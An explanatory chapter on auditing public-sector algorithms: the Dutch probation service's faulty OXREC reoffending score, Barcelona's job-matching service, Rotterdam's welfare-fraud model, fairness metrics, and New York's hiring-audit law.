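Even if the code had been faultless, the Dutch service would have been using a model developed on a different population. The model's developers derived its parameters from 37,100 people in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The service also applies them to suspects, some of whom have never been imprisoned or convicted. To check whether a model still works in such a setting, researchers usually judge its predictions by discrimination and calibration.

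Discrimination, in this statistical sense, is the ability to rank people. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Fazel and colleagues tested OXREC on 15,401 Dutch offenders from 2011 and 2012 and obtained an AUC of 0.68 for violent reoffending among released prisoners. The Inspectorate calls this "limited" and the 0.75 in the original Swedish study "reasonable". *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.71.

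A score is well calibrated if predicted risks match actual reoffending rates, so that about 20 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 20 per cent reoffend. The Swedish formula was not well calibrated in the Netherlands, where 44 per cent of released prisoners committed a new offence within two years, compared with 59 per cent in Sweden. Fazel and colleagues therefore fitted new values of S and c and kept the parameters for the individual facts. This corrected the calibration but could not improve the ranking within either group, because the order of people in each group stayed the same.

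An AUC check on each group separately would probably have missed the swapped formulas, because AUC measures only how well the scores rank people. The wrong formula raises the scores of everyone who has not been in detention but hardly changes their order. A calibration check on the live software should have revealed the error, since the software would have predicted far more reoffending in that group than occurred. The service did not validate the tool periodically after 2018, and its software tests were too limited to catch the errors.

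The service also changed how the inputs are defined. In Sweden, a person counted as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch staff also count volunteering and caring for children. The Inspectorate noted such differences for eleven of the thirteen inputs. A parameter measures the effect of an input as the developers defined it, so changing the definition can make the parameter wrong even if its value stays the same.

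Two of the original fifteen inputs are missing. One is severe mental disorder, such as psychosis, which the Dutch data for the 2019 study did not record. Officers cannot enter it, and the software scores everyone as not having it, so people with psychosis get too low a score.

The other is migration background, which the service removed because scoring people by ethnicity would be direct discrimination. Instead of retraining the model without it, the developer gave everybody 30.75 per cent of the parameter, which was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners. In the published formula for general reoffending this parameter is negative (−0.1275), so a migration background lowered the score a little. Averaging the parameter therefore raises the scores of the people the change was meant to protect. If the full model would put a non-detained person at 50 per cent, that person now gets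 about 52.4 with a migration background and about 49 without one.

Two remaining inputs, the neighbourhood score and income, are also disputed. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes both inputs as likely proxies for race or nationality. An organisation may use such proxies only under strict conditions, such as proof that they substantially improve the predictions. The probation service had replied to Van Dijck that the neighbourhood score changes the result by only 0 to 2 per cent on average. The Inspectorate argued that an input with so little effect can hardly be necessary, and concluded that the current use of both inputs is prohibited.

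The government has not gone that far. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, State Secretary for Justice Van Bruggen accepted that ignoring such factors could make estimates less realistic. The service would remove an input only if it led to unjustified distinctions. Nobody had yet measured whether the scores put any group at a disadvantage, so the Inspectorate based its conclusion on the kind of input and the missing justification.

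### Recomputing 2.9 million combinations

Calculating one non-detained person's score by hand would have exposed the swap, but not the combined effect of all the faults. To measure that effect, the Inspectorate built a dataset of every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million in all, and computed the score for each one twice. The first run used the published parameters and Dutch formulas, with both missing inputs restored. The second reproduced the service's software, including its errors and omissions.

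This is reperformance at its most complete. Unlike the sample of housing benefit awards, the comparison has no sampling error.

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Right category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average error where the risk was too low | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average error where the risk was too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

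The predicted probability was wrong for every combination, but often by too little to change the risk category. A person given 35 per cent instead of 37, for example, is still a medium risk. Swapping the formulas for detained and non-detained people affected the results for violent reoffending less because those formulas are more alike.

### Whether 21 per cent of people got the wrong category

The software put about 21 per cent of the combinations in the wrong category for general reoffending, but the share of people it misclassified may differ. In describing its method, the Inspectorate does not mention weighting combinations by how often they occur. Without weighting, a rare combination counts as much as a common one. Women, for example, would make up half of an unweighted list of combinations, but they were 6 per cent of the prisoners and 12 per cent of the non-prisoners in the Dutch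 data of Fazel and colleagues.

Length of detention probably matters most. Three of the formula's four categories for it are six months or longer, and people in those three get the wrong formula and too low a score. If each category fills an equal part of the list, long detentions make up most of it, which may be why the Inspectorate found too low a risk in 75 per cent of the combinations. In the Dutch data, only about 13 per cent of people had spent six months or more in detention. Another 45 per cent had spent less time there and would have received the right formula by accident. The other 41 per cent had not been in detention and would have received the formula that scores them too high.

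The overall error rate can depend heavily on the share of long detentions. Suppose, for illustration, that the software puts 25 per cent of the long-detention combinations in the wrong category and 10 per cent of the rest. The overall error rate is then 21 per cent on a list that is three-quarters long detentions, but 12 per cent among people of whom 13 per cent had a long detention. If the two rates are instead 15 and 40 per cent, the overall rate is still 21 per cent on the list but 37 per cent among the people.

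The direction of the errors is just as uncertain. The Inspectorate wrote that correct scores would mostly have been higher. That is true of the combinations, but among real people, scores that were too high may have been at least as common. Fazel and colleagues found that very few non-prisoners should score above 50 per cent, so the swap may well have labelled people as high risk when the right formula would almost never have done so.

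The 21 per cent also combines the effects of two kinds of fault, software errors and omitted inputs. The correct run included the two missing inputs, so fixing all three software errors would not bring the difference to zero. "Correct" here means only that the run follows the Swedish parameters, and the comparison cannot capture the effect of the changed definitions.

The data that the service has collected with the tool since 2018 would allow a better estimate. The Inspectorate remarked that the service could have used them to retrain the model. Running both calculations on those records would give the share of actual people in the wrong category, though it would not capture the effect of mental disorders and migration backgrounds that the tool did not ask about.

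Public statements were less careful than the calculation. According to the press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), the risk was wrong in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". This rounds 21 per cent up to a quarter and treats combinations of inputs as recommendations about people. In the full report, the Inspectorate stated that it had not traced how the scores affected advice, or what prosecutors and courts did with that advice. The MP Struijs repeated the figure of a quarter in a parliamentary question about wrongly assessed cases. Van Bruggen answered with the figures of 21 and 6 per cent, but still called them cases (Struijs and Van Bruggen (2026), *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*).

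### How much staff relied on the score

Whether a wrong score harmed anyone depends on what the probation officer did with it. Officers first complete a questionnaire on nine areas of a person's life, such as housing, finances and attitude. Then they fill in OXREC, see the result, and give their own final judgement. The service calls the tool a "mirror" for that judgement and lets officers depart from the tool's result if they give reasons.

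In 2023 and 2024 the final judgement matched OXREC in 78 per cent of cases. For three other tools, which the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, the figure was 82.1 per cent.

Agreement at this level does not prove that staff deferred to the tools. Officers and the formula both use criminal history, work and drug use, so two sound, independent judgements would often match. Some would also match by chance. If the officers' ratings and the formula's ratings were each 50 per cent low, 35 per cent medium and 15 per cent high, and were unrelated, they would still agree in about 40 per cent of cases. The Inspectorate acknowledged that it could not establish what officers would have concluded without the tool.

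Its evidence about how officers use the score is more telling. The software prompts officers for their final judgement immediately after displaying the score, which encourages them to anchor on it. They do not see the parameters and cannot tell which fact raised a score. A training podcast told them that their judgement was as reliable as a coin toss, and suggested that if they disagreed with the tool, they could check whether the score was only one or two points from the next category and adjust their judgement accordingly. The software's average error across the combinations was several times that margin.

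The five officers the Inspectorate interviewed said the tool counted as much as their own estimate, spared them some thought and sometimes settled a doubtful case. Some also said that they still had to justify the estimate in full and could depart from the score. A VU Amsterdam study cited by the Inspectorate found that the OXREC score and the person's criminal history had the most influence on the final judgement, and that the score was the strongest single factor for violent reoffending. The researchers did not consider the score decisive. Like agreement between the score and the judgement, this statistical influence does not prove that officers relied on the score, because they may weigh the same facts in the same way as the tool.

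The direct way to test whether the score drives officers' judgements is to have officers record a judgement before they see the score, then count how often they change it and in which direction. The software errors allow a second test, because officers who judged independently should have disagreed with OXREC more often when the faulty software gave the wrong category. The service repaired the swap in the autumn of 2025, so the scores of non-detained people must have dropped from one week to the next. If the officers' judgements dropped at the same time, the score was driving them.

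### Whether the formula counts as AI

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling. The Inspectorate considers OXREC exempt from the ban because an officer makes the final estimate. That exemption would be much harder to defend if officers merely copied the score. The Inspectorate instead classifies OXREC as a high-risk system, which must meet requirements on risk management, data, logging, accuracy and human oversight. It expects these requirements to apply to OXREC from August 2030.

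All this assumes that OXREC is AI, which the probation service denied because the tool does not keep learning. That argument is weak. Under the Act, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, but does not have to. Most machine-learning systems in use do not learn continuously either, as Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) explain in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*.

It is harder to settle whether OXREC "infers" how to produce its output, as the Act's definition requires. The Inspectorate argues that it does, because a computer derived the parameters from labelled examples of prisoners who did or did not reoffend, which is supervised machine learning. The technique, Cox regression, dates from the 1970s and is widely used in medical statistics. People decide beforehand which facts the model uses and how they combine, and the computer estimates only the weights. A neural network can also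 learn groupings that nobody specified, such as young suspects with many convictions. On a strict reading of "infer", that difference could put OXREC outside the law.

Bijlsma and colleagues find both readings defensible. They point out that the method behind many spam filters also estimates only weights within a fixed structure, yet everybody calls it machine learning. The European Commission's guidelines lean towards a broad reading but are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. A broad reading would bring much everyday statistics in education, credit and medicine under the definition, while a narrow one would leave out a score that can affect a person's liberty, in a field that the Act lists as high-risk.

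They are less convinced by the Inspectorate's view that the three tools for sexual offences are not AI because people devised their scoring rules. Those rules also rest on statistical research, and the exception for human-made rules seems meant for tasks like sorting a database.

The outcome of the dispute will determine which legal criteria an auditor may apply to OXREC in future, but a swapped formula is an arithmetic error under either reading.

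### The pause

The Inspectorate told the boards of the three organisations its first findings in July 2025. It thought the logical step was to repair the errors as soon as possible, or to suspend the tool if that could not happen quickly, but noted that it had not examined how a suspension would affect the service's work. The service repaired the swap that autumn and paused its use of OXREC on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, staff would have used it about 25,000 times between the July warning and the pause. Van Bruggen defended the delay in the answers to Struijs, saying that new working arrangements took time and that the service did not consider an earlier pause responsible.

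Officers now estimate the risk without the score, with a second colleague or a peer review as a check. The tools for sexual offences remain in use because the Inspectorate found no errors in their code. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the service has commissioned a data protection impact assessment and intends to restart OXREC, but will first verify all of the software. The ministry promised parliament a progress report in the autumn of 2026.

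The same letter rules out tracing the consequences for past advice because nobody can reconstruct a human judgement afterwards. That is true of a single report, but the service could still recompute the old scores, find the people whose category was wrong, and compare the advice they received with the advice for similar people. When the MP Coenradie asked whether anyone had demonstrably received an unjustly heavy punishment because of the tool, Van Bruggen answered no, but that answer is weak evidence because nobody has looked.

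### What exhaustive recomputation requires

The Inspectorate could be this exact because two conditions held. One was that every input had a known correct output. The published formula gives a single number for each set of answers, so any other number is an error, whoever does the checking. This standard applies only to the calculation. According to Fazel and colleagues' figures, even when OXREC works as intended, about 40 per cent of the released prisoners it rates as high risk for general reoffending do not reoffend within two years.

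The other condition was that the inputs could be counted. Most of the thirteen questions have between two and five possible answers. Age and the neighbourhood score have more, but their values fall into a finite number of steps, and an ordinary computer can easily process 2.9 million combinations.

A language model meets neither condition. With a modest vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^94 possible strings of twenty fragments. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible questions to list, so an auditor has to test a sample. There is also no published formula for the right answer. If a claimant asks a chatbot whether to report a new job, several differently worded replies may be correct, and a reply that is accurate in every sentence may leave out the deadline. An auditor with the model and its settings can sometimes reproduce a reply, but that shows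 only that the reply came from the model. Someone who knows the benefit rules still has to judge whether each reply is right.

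## Auditing outcomes in a job service and a welfare-fraud model

When a model derives its own rules from past cases, or an employee picks five names from a list of fifty, there is no published formula for the right answer, as there was for OXREC. The Netherlands Court of Audit looked mainly at controls, but an auditor can also count how many people a system selects from each group and, if the facts of their cases later become known, how many it selected wrongly.

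An auditor of a public job service in Barcelona had five years of its decisions but could not inspect its software. Journalists obtained the software behind a welfare-fraud model in Rotterdam, but no record of who had broken the rules.

### Seven steps from vacancy to hire

Barcelona Activa, the city council's development agency, runs a service that proposes registered job seekers to employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the service using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy. Galdón-Clavell works for the audit firm Eticas, and the audit was part of an EU research project.

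The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the employer's wishes into search terms and runs them on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, which returns a list of matching profiles. The analyst then picks a shortlist and passes it to the employer, who interviews and hires.

The agency does not record the search terms, the profiles that the search left out or the reasons for a shortlist. TalentClue lets analysts filter people by sex and age, and nobody logs when they do, so an auditor could not find out if an analyst had excluded everyone over 50. The vendor did not show the agency or the auditors how the platform matches and ranks people.

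The auditors could still compare selection rates, meaning the share of each group that gets through a step. If analysts shortlist 90 of 1,000 women and 120 of 1,000 men, the rates are 9 and 12 per cent and the ratio is 0.75. US employment guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. EU and Spanish law set no such figure, so Galdón-Clavell uses 0.80 only as a benchmark.

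### Where women and older people dropped out

Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates, slightly more than their share of the city's labour force. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6 per cent of the labour force but were almost absent from the records. The agency may have failed to reach them, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when cleaning the data. Data cleaning would explain a near-total absence at least as well as discrimination would, since discrimination would normally leave some older candidates in the records.

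At the matching stage, the service paired women's profiles with vacancies whose minimum salary averaged €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men. The gap also appeared within 15 of the 20 sectors, so women's tendency to work in different sectors from men does not fully explain it.

The shortlists differed most for full-time and mid-salary jobs.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
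|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The rate for men is below 9.5 per cent in every salary band but 11.89 per cent overall, so many records probably lack a salary and the bands cover only some of the vacancies.

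Age also made a difference. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4 per cent of women and 13.3 per cent of men. In real estate and architecture, women were 27 per cent of the matched candidates but under 15 per cent of those shortlisted, while in healthcare their share rose from matching to shortlisting.

The findings on smaller groups are much weaker. Analysts shortlisted ten of the 285 entries for non-binary candidates (3.5 per cent); at the rate for men, they would have shortlisted about 34. The agency forwarded none of the 285 to an employer, but this is little evidence of a disparity because it forwarded only about one in 200 entries even for Spanish candidates. The 285 entries may also belong to a handful of people who appear repeatedly. Repeated entries are a problem for the whole audit, because standard significance tests assume independent observations and so overstate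 the strength of the evidence.

The paper puts the group from outside the EU at 242 and its forwarding rate at 0.077 per cent, which together imply that about a fifth of one person was forwarded. At least one of those numbers must be wrong or refer to something else. Galdón-Clavell describes the findings on origin and on non-binary candidates as only indicative.

### What the overall figures hid

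Women were 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, so their hiring rate was about 0.93 times men's. The difference was not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of only overall selection rates, like the bias audits New York City requires by law, would have passed the system and missed every disparity in the table. Equal numbers of hires can hide that one group gets the part-time and lower-paid jobs.

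The argument is sound, but the hiring figures are weak evidence for it because the agency does not systematically collect outcomes after the shortlist. No one tested TalentClue by itself either. A test with fixed queries could show whether the platform ranks women lower than equally qualified men, but it would not detect bias from an analyst who chooses slanted search terms or passes over women on the returned list.

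The audit result also depended on the date. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall rate fell from about 18 to 9 per cent, which alone would have halved the gap. The gap shrank by more than that, so women's relative position also improved. If the two groups were equally large, the ratio of women's rate to men's rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. On those figures, an auditor using the 0.80 benchmark would have failed the service in 2017 and passed it in 2022, although the agency documented no retraining or deliberate correction in between.

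GAO's four elements of a finding include the condition and its cause, and here the auditors had good evidence only for the condition. The data don't include candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience, and 24 per cent of records lack the candidate's gender. The disparities could have come from the pool of candidates, the platform or the analysts. Galdón-Clavell therefore recommends that agencies record search terms and human decisions, and that they secure access to a vendor's documentation and test results when they buy the software.

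### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to call in for a check. According to the Pulitzer Center, the consultancy Accenture, which helped build the model, promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", and the alderman Richard Moti said there was no bias in its input or output.

The model used 315 facts about each person, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on appearance. It was trained on past checks, each labelled by whether officials had found a breach of the rules, deliberate or not. It was a gradient boosting machine made up of 500 decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. The model added up the trees' results and converted the sum into a risk score between 0 and 1. Each year the city checked about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores.

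The city's own audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, examined the model first. Its April 2021 report, *Gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured technology"), found that responsibility for the model was poorly organised and that nobody could trace how the city had made its ethical choices. Recipients could not see what part the model had played in their invitation. The city also had no guidelines for evaluating algorithms and did not check whether they performed better than older methods. The office warned that low literacy could act as a proxy for a characteristic such as ethnicity, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. These findings concern the city's controls, and the office described bias as a possibility.

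The city accepted all six recommendations. The trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten went further in *Brief FNV en Platform over Gekleurde Technologie* (2021), asking the council to halt risk profiling until it was clear whether it could be lawful. Rotterdam stopped using the model that year. An article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund links the pause to the auditors' findings, while the city later said that its own tests had uncovered bias it could not remove.

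### Rebuilding the experiment from the model file

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, wanted to measure what the audit office had described as a risk. After almost two years of requests to governments across Europe, it had the source code and trained model from Rotterdam, more than any other agency had given it. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead, but the file underlying the charts contained the data, without names or postcodes. The city called this a mistake and asked the journalists to delete the data. After taking legal advice, they kept it for the analysis and planned to delete it after publication.

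With the model and the data, they could run two tests. In the first, they scored the real people and compared how many men and women landed in the top tenth of scores. In the second, they made two copies of the dataset, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Because nothing else changed, any difference in scores came from the model's use of sex.

On average, women scored about 0.01 higher than men in the first test and almost 0.02 higher in the second. Being a woman raised the score, but other characteristics more common among women partly offset the increase. Parents were 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data as a whole, but only 1.09 times as common when the journalists changed parenthood alone. Other facts about parents' lives therefore raised their scores and accounted for most of the difference.

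When the journalists edited the data so that everyone had poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.22 times as many people as when everyone had good Dutch. It flagged more than five times as many people when everyone was listed as a migrant mother as when everyone was listed as a single Dutch man.

Some of these copies describe unlikely people, such as a pensioner with a toddler, and their scores matter little because the model would never be used to score such people. The journalists repeated the tests on artificial data and got mostly similar results. They also found only 52 people under 27 in the training data, where a representative set of that size would have had about 880. Age was the most important input, and the model gave young people higher scores based on very few examples.

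The reconstruction showed that the model treated people differently because of sex and language, which contradicts the claim of no bias. It could not show whether the model wrongly flagged women or migrants more often, because Rotterdam withheld the labels recording what each check found.

### Equal selection rates, unequal errors

With those labels, an auditor can calculate two further rates. The false positive rate is the share of people with nothing wrong whom the system selects. The false negative rate is the share of people with something wrong whom it misses.

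Suppose a city checks 100 people from each of two groups of 1,000, and that someone knows the truth about all of them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with an irregularity | 400 | 100 |
| Selected, with an irregularity | 80 | 20 |
| Selected, with nothing wrong | 20 | 80 |
| Selection rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 600, or 3.3% | 80 of 900, or 8.9% |
| False negative rate | 320 of 400, or 80% | 80 of 100, or 80% |

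Selection rates are the same for both groups, but people in group B whose benefits are in order are more than two and a half times as likely to face a check as their counterparts in group A.

### The people nobody checked

In practice, officials learn whether a benefit was correct only by checking it. If they check only the people the model selects, they can count its false alarms but not the irregularities it misses. These checks would not reveal, for example, that a model had missed every irregularity among older men.

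Data from past investigations can overstate how common irregularities are. Rotterdam's training data came from random checks, anonymous tips and "theme" investigations of particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the data had an irregularity, compared with about 21 per cent in a random sample of recipients. Applying the training-data rate to all the city's welfare recipients would have given an estimate of 15,000 people with irregularities instead of about 6,300.

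The mixture can also teach a model false patterns. Lighthouse Reports gives an example in which tips uncover more fraud than theme investigations do. If officials find women mostly through tips and men mostly through theme investigations, the model will associate women with fraud even when both sexes break the rules equally often.

The agency in Barcelona has a similar problem because it never learns how a rejected candidate would have done in the job. It also does not know who was missing from a search result.

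### Random control samples and their cost

The remedy is to check some people at random, whatever their score. Rotterdam had done this alongside its other methods, and the 21 per cent figure comes from those random checks.

The city's evaluation found the model 50 per cent better than random selection. If that means 50 per cent more hits, 1,000 checks would find about 315 irregularities, compared with 210 among 1,000 people drawn at random. The random sample's rate of 21 per cent implies that about 6,300 of the 30,000 people have irregularities. The model's selection would include 315 of them, a false negative rate of 95 per cent, and 685 of the 23,700 others, a false positive rate of 2.9 per cent. Even a perfect model limited to 1,000 checks would miss 84 per cent of the people with irregularities, so an auditor should compare the model with the best result that 1,000 checks could achieve.

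By the same arithmetic, replacing 1,000 model-based checks with random ones means finding 105 fewer irregularities and calling in 105 more people who have done nothing wrong. Checks can be a burden, and Lighthouse Reports describes home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. The city replied in a letter to the council that these re-examinations are periodic conversations, and that fraud investigations are separate and use no algorithm (Gemeente Rotterdam, *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers*, 2023).

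A smaller sample costs less but is less precise. With 1,000 random checks, an auditor can place the true share of recipients with an irregularity between about 18.5 and 23.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 200, the range is about 15 to 27 per cent. Comparing groups requires a larger sample, because a random 1,000 would include only about 70 people under 27. If 21 per cent of them had an irregularity, the range for that group would be about 11 to 31 per cent. A city can pool checks from several years, provided the rules and the recipients have not changed much.

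Officials must also check everyone with equal care. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken (Pilotfase)* (2023) states that the officials doing the checks do not know how the city selected a person, which keeps a high score from prompting a more suspicious search. Even so, a random sample reveals only what a check can find, and officials will miss a well-hidden job whether the city selected the person at random or by score.

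After dropping the old model, Rotterdam selected people at random and began work on a replacement. It planned to train the new model only on randomly selected cases and to use methods simple enough that it could explain an individual score. By September 2023 it had paused work on the replacement too. Withdrawing an algorithm can also have drawbacks. The Netherlands Court of Audit noted that when the Social Insurance Bank withdrew an algorithm for personal budget applications, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

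The city also changed how it supervises algorithms in general. Gemeente Rotterdam (2021) planned an algorithm expert role and an advisory board, the council adopted governance rules in 2022, and Gemeente Rotterdam (2025) proposed revising them.

### Which measure should be the criterion?

Even with good data on outcomes, auditors still have to decide which rates should be equal. In the two-group example, if engineers adjusted the model so that both groups had a false positive rate of 5 per cent and a false negative rate of 80 per cent, it would select 110 people from group A and 65 from group B, so the selection rates would differ. Of those selected, 73 per cent in group A would have an irregularity but only 31 per cent in group B, so a flag would be much weaker evidence against someone in group B.

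The conflict is mathematical. If p is the share of a group with an irregularity, then

selection rate = p × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − p) × false positive rate

When the share of people with irregularities differs between groups and both error rates are the same across groups, the selection rates can match only if the model flags people with and without irregularities equally often, which would make it useless for detecting them.

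Comparing selection rates requires no outcome data, so biased records of past investigations cannot distort it. But it counts every difference as a fault, even where one group really does have more irregularities. Requiring equal false positive rates protects people who have done nothing wrong. The news organisation ProPublica criticised COMPAS, a US reoffending score, on this basis after finding that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. However, measuring false positives requires reliable outcome data, and recorded fraud partly reflects where officials have looked.

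What selection means for the person also matters. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) sets out a committee's advice on Rotterdam's model. The committee, convened by the foundation Algorithm Audit, would allow more profiling if a check were mainly an offer of help, and less if it treated people as suspects. The same reasoning applies to the choice of error rate. If a check is a burden, the harm falls on people the system wrongly selects (false positives). If it brings help with a difficult form, or if selection means a place on a shortlist, as in Barcelona, the harm falls on people the system wrongly leaves out.

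The committee made similar judgements when it listed acceptable inputs. It accepted age, missed appointments and living arrangements, and rejected sex, postcode, low literacy and number of children. Another committee could reasonably object to age, because the model penalised young people heavily.

An auditor can apply a legal ban on discrimination, but the law rarely specifies how to weigh an unnecessary check on one person against a missed overpayment to another. Rotterdam's audit office took a similar view when it returned to the subject in 2024. Its director, Marjolein van Asselt, told the council that politicians had to set the policy framework themselves rather than leave it to officials, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*. An unelected auditor who chose a measure alone would be making the same kind of policy choice.

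The auditor can still calculate all the rates, show the council the drawbacks of each option, and check whether the city kept to the one it chose. Rotterdam's code contained a script to test whether the model over-selected people by sex, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had not used the script.

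## New York checks a law that requires audits of hiring software

New York City sets in advance which rates auditors must compare, whereas the auditors in Barcelona and the journalists who examined Rotterdam's model chose their own. Its Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021, forbids employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, reports that no other jurisdiction had previously required such audits of commercial systems. The study examined how employers responded to the law, and the state's auditor later examined how well the city enforced it.

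### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". These use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank or classify people, and they "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines "substantially" so that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

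Suppose two employers rent the same software for scoring CVs. The first interviews the twenty applicants with the highest scores. The second has a recruiter read every CV, and gives the recruiter's opinion a weight of 60 per cent and the score 40. The law requires an audit only for the first employer, and applicants cannot tell which method an employer uses.

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, limits the law to tools that assess people who have applied for a specific position. Software that searches a bank of CVs for people to contact is exempt. Much of Barcelona's service, in which analysts searched among registered job seekers, would therefore probably not have needed an audit in New York.

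An employer that uses a covered tool must have it audited every year and post a summary of the results on the employment section of its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. The notice has to explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

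The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Within those limits, the employer can choose any auditor. The department keeps no list of approved auditors.

### The impact ratio

For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates a selection rate and then an impact ratio:

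impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the city rule's worked example, the software selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0 per cent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0 per cent), so the ratio for women is 47.0 ÷ 48.0, or 0.98. Among groups that combine sex with race or ethnicity, white men have the highest rate, at 215 of 412 (52.2 per cent). The software selects seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women (41.2 per cent), which gives a ratio of 0.79, just under the 0.80 benchmark from the 1978 US guidelines.

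If the software had selected one more of those 17 women, their ratio would have been 0.90. Because ratios for small groups are this unstable, the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, such as these women, who make up 0.7 per cent. The summary must still include the group's size and selection rate.

When software scores people without selecting them, the auditor instead finds the median score and compares the share of each group above it. This can miss a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 are men and 4 are women, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

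Several employers may also share one audit of their combined data, even if they used the tool to fill different jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for allowing this, because merging the data blurs differences between positions. For example, a tool might select 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for warehouse jobs, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for office jobs. In each job, the disadvantaged sex is selected at 0.60 times the rate of the other, but the combined data show the same rate for both sexes, 80 out of 200.

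The required calculation does not cover age or disability. *Null Compliance* mentions a company that settled with the federal government in 2023 over a hiring system that automatically rejected older applicants. A New York bias audit would not have had to detect this. The ratio also does not measure error rates, such as how often a tool wrongly rejects good candidates from each group.

The law sets no minimum ratio either. Under Local Law 144, an employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.50 may keep using the tool, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. In GAO's terms, the audit establishes a condition but has no criterion to judge it by. The law also leaves much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

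### Looking for audits at 391 employers

In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell students checked 391 employers for the audits and notices. Researchers had drawn the employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles as a determined applicant might. The researchers then verified the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

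| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only eleven employers had posted both documents. The researchers argue that nobody can conclude from this that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law, because some of the possible reasons for a missing document are lawful and others are violations. An employer for which the students found nothing might not use such a tool. It might never have heard of the law, have decided that its tool falls outside it, or still be waiting for an auditor. It might also have paid for an audit and kept the result private, sent its notices by email, or posted everything on a page that the students did not find.

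The researchers called this "null compliance". An outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because only the employer knows how much weight it gives the software. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

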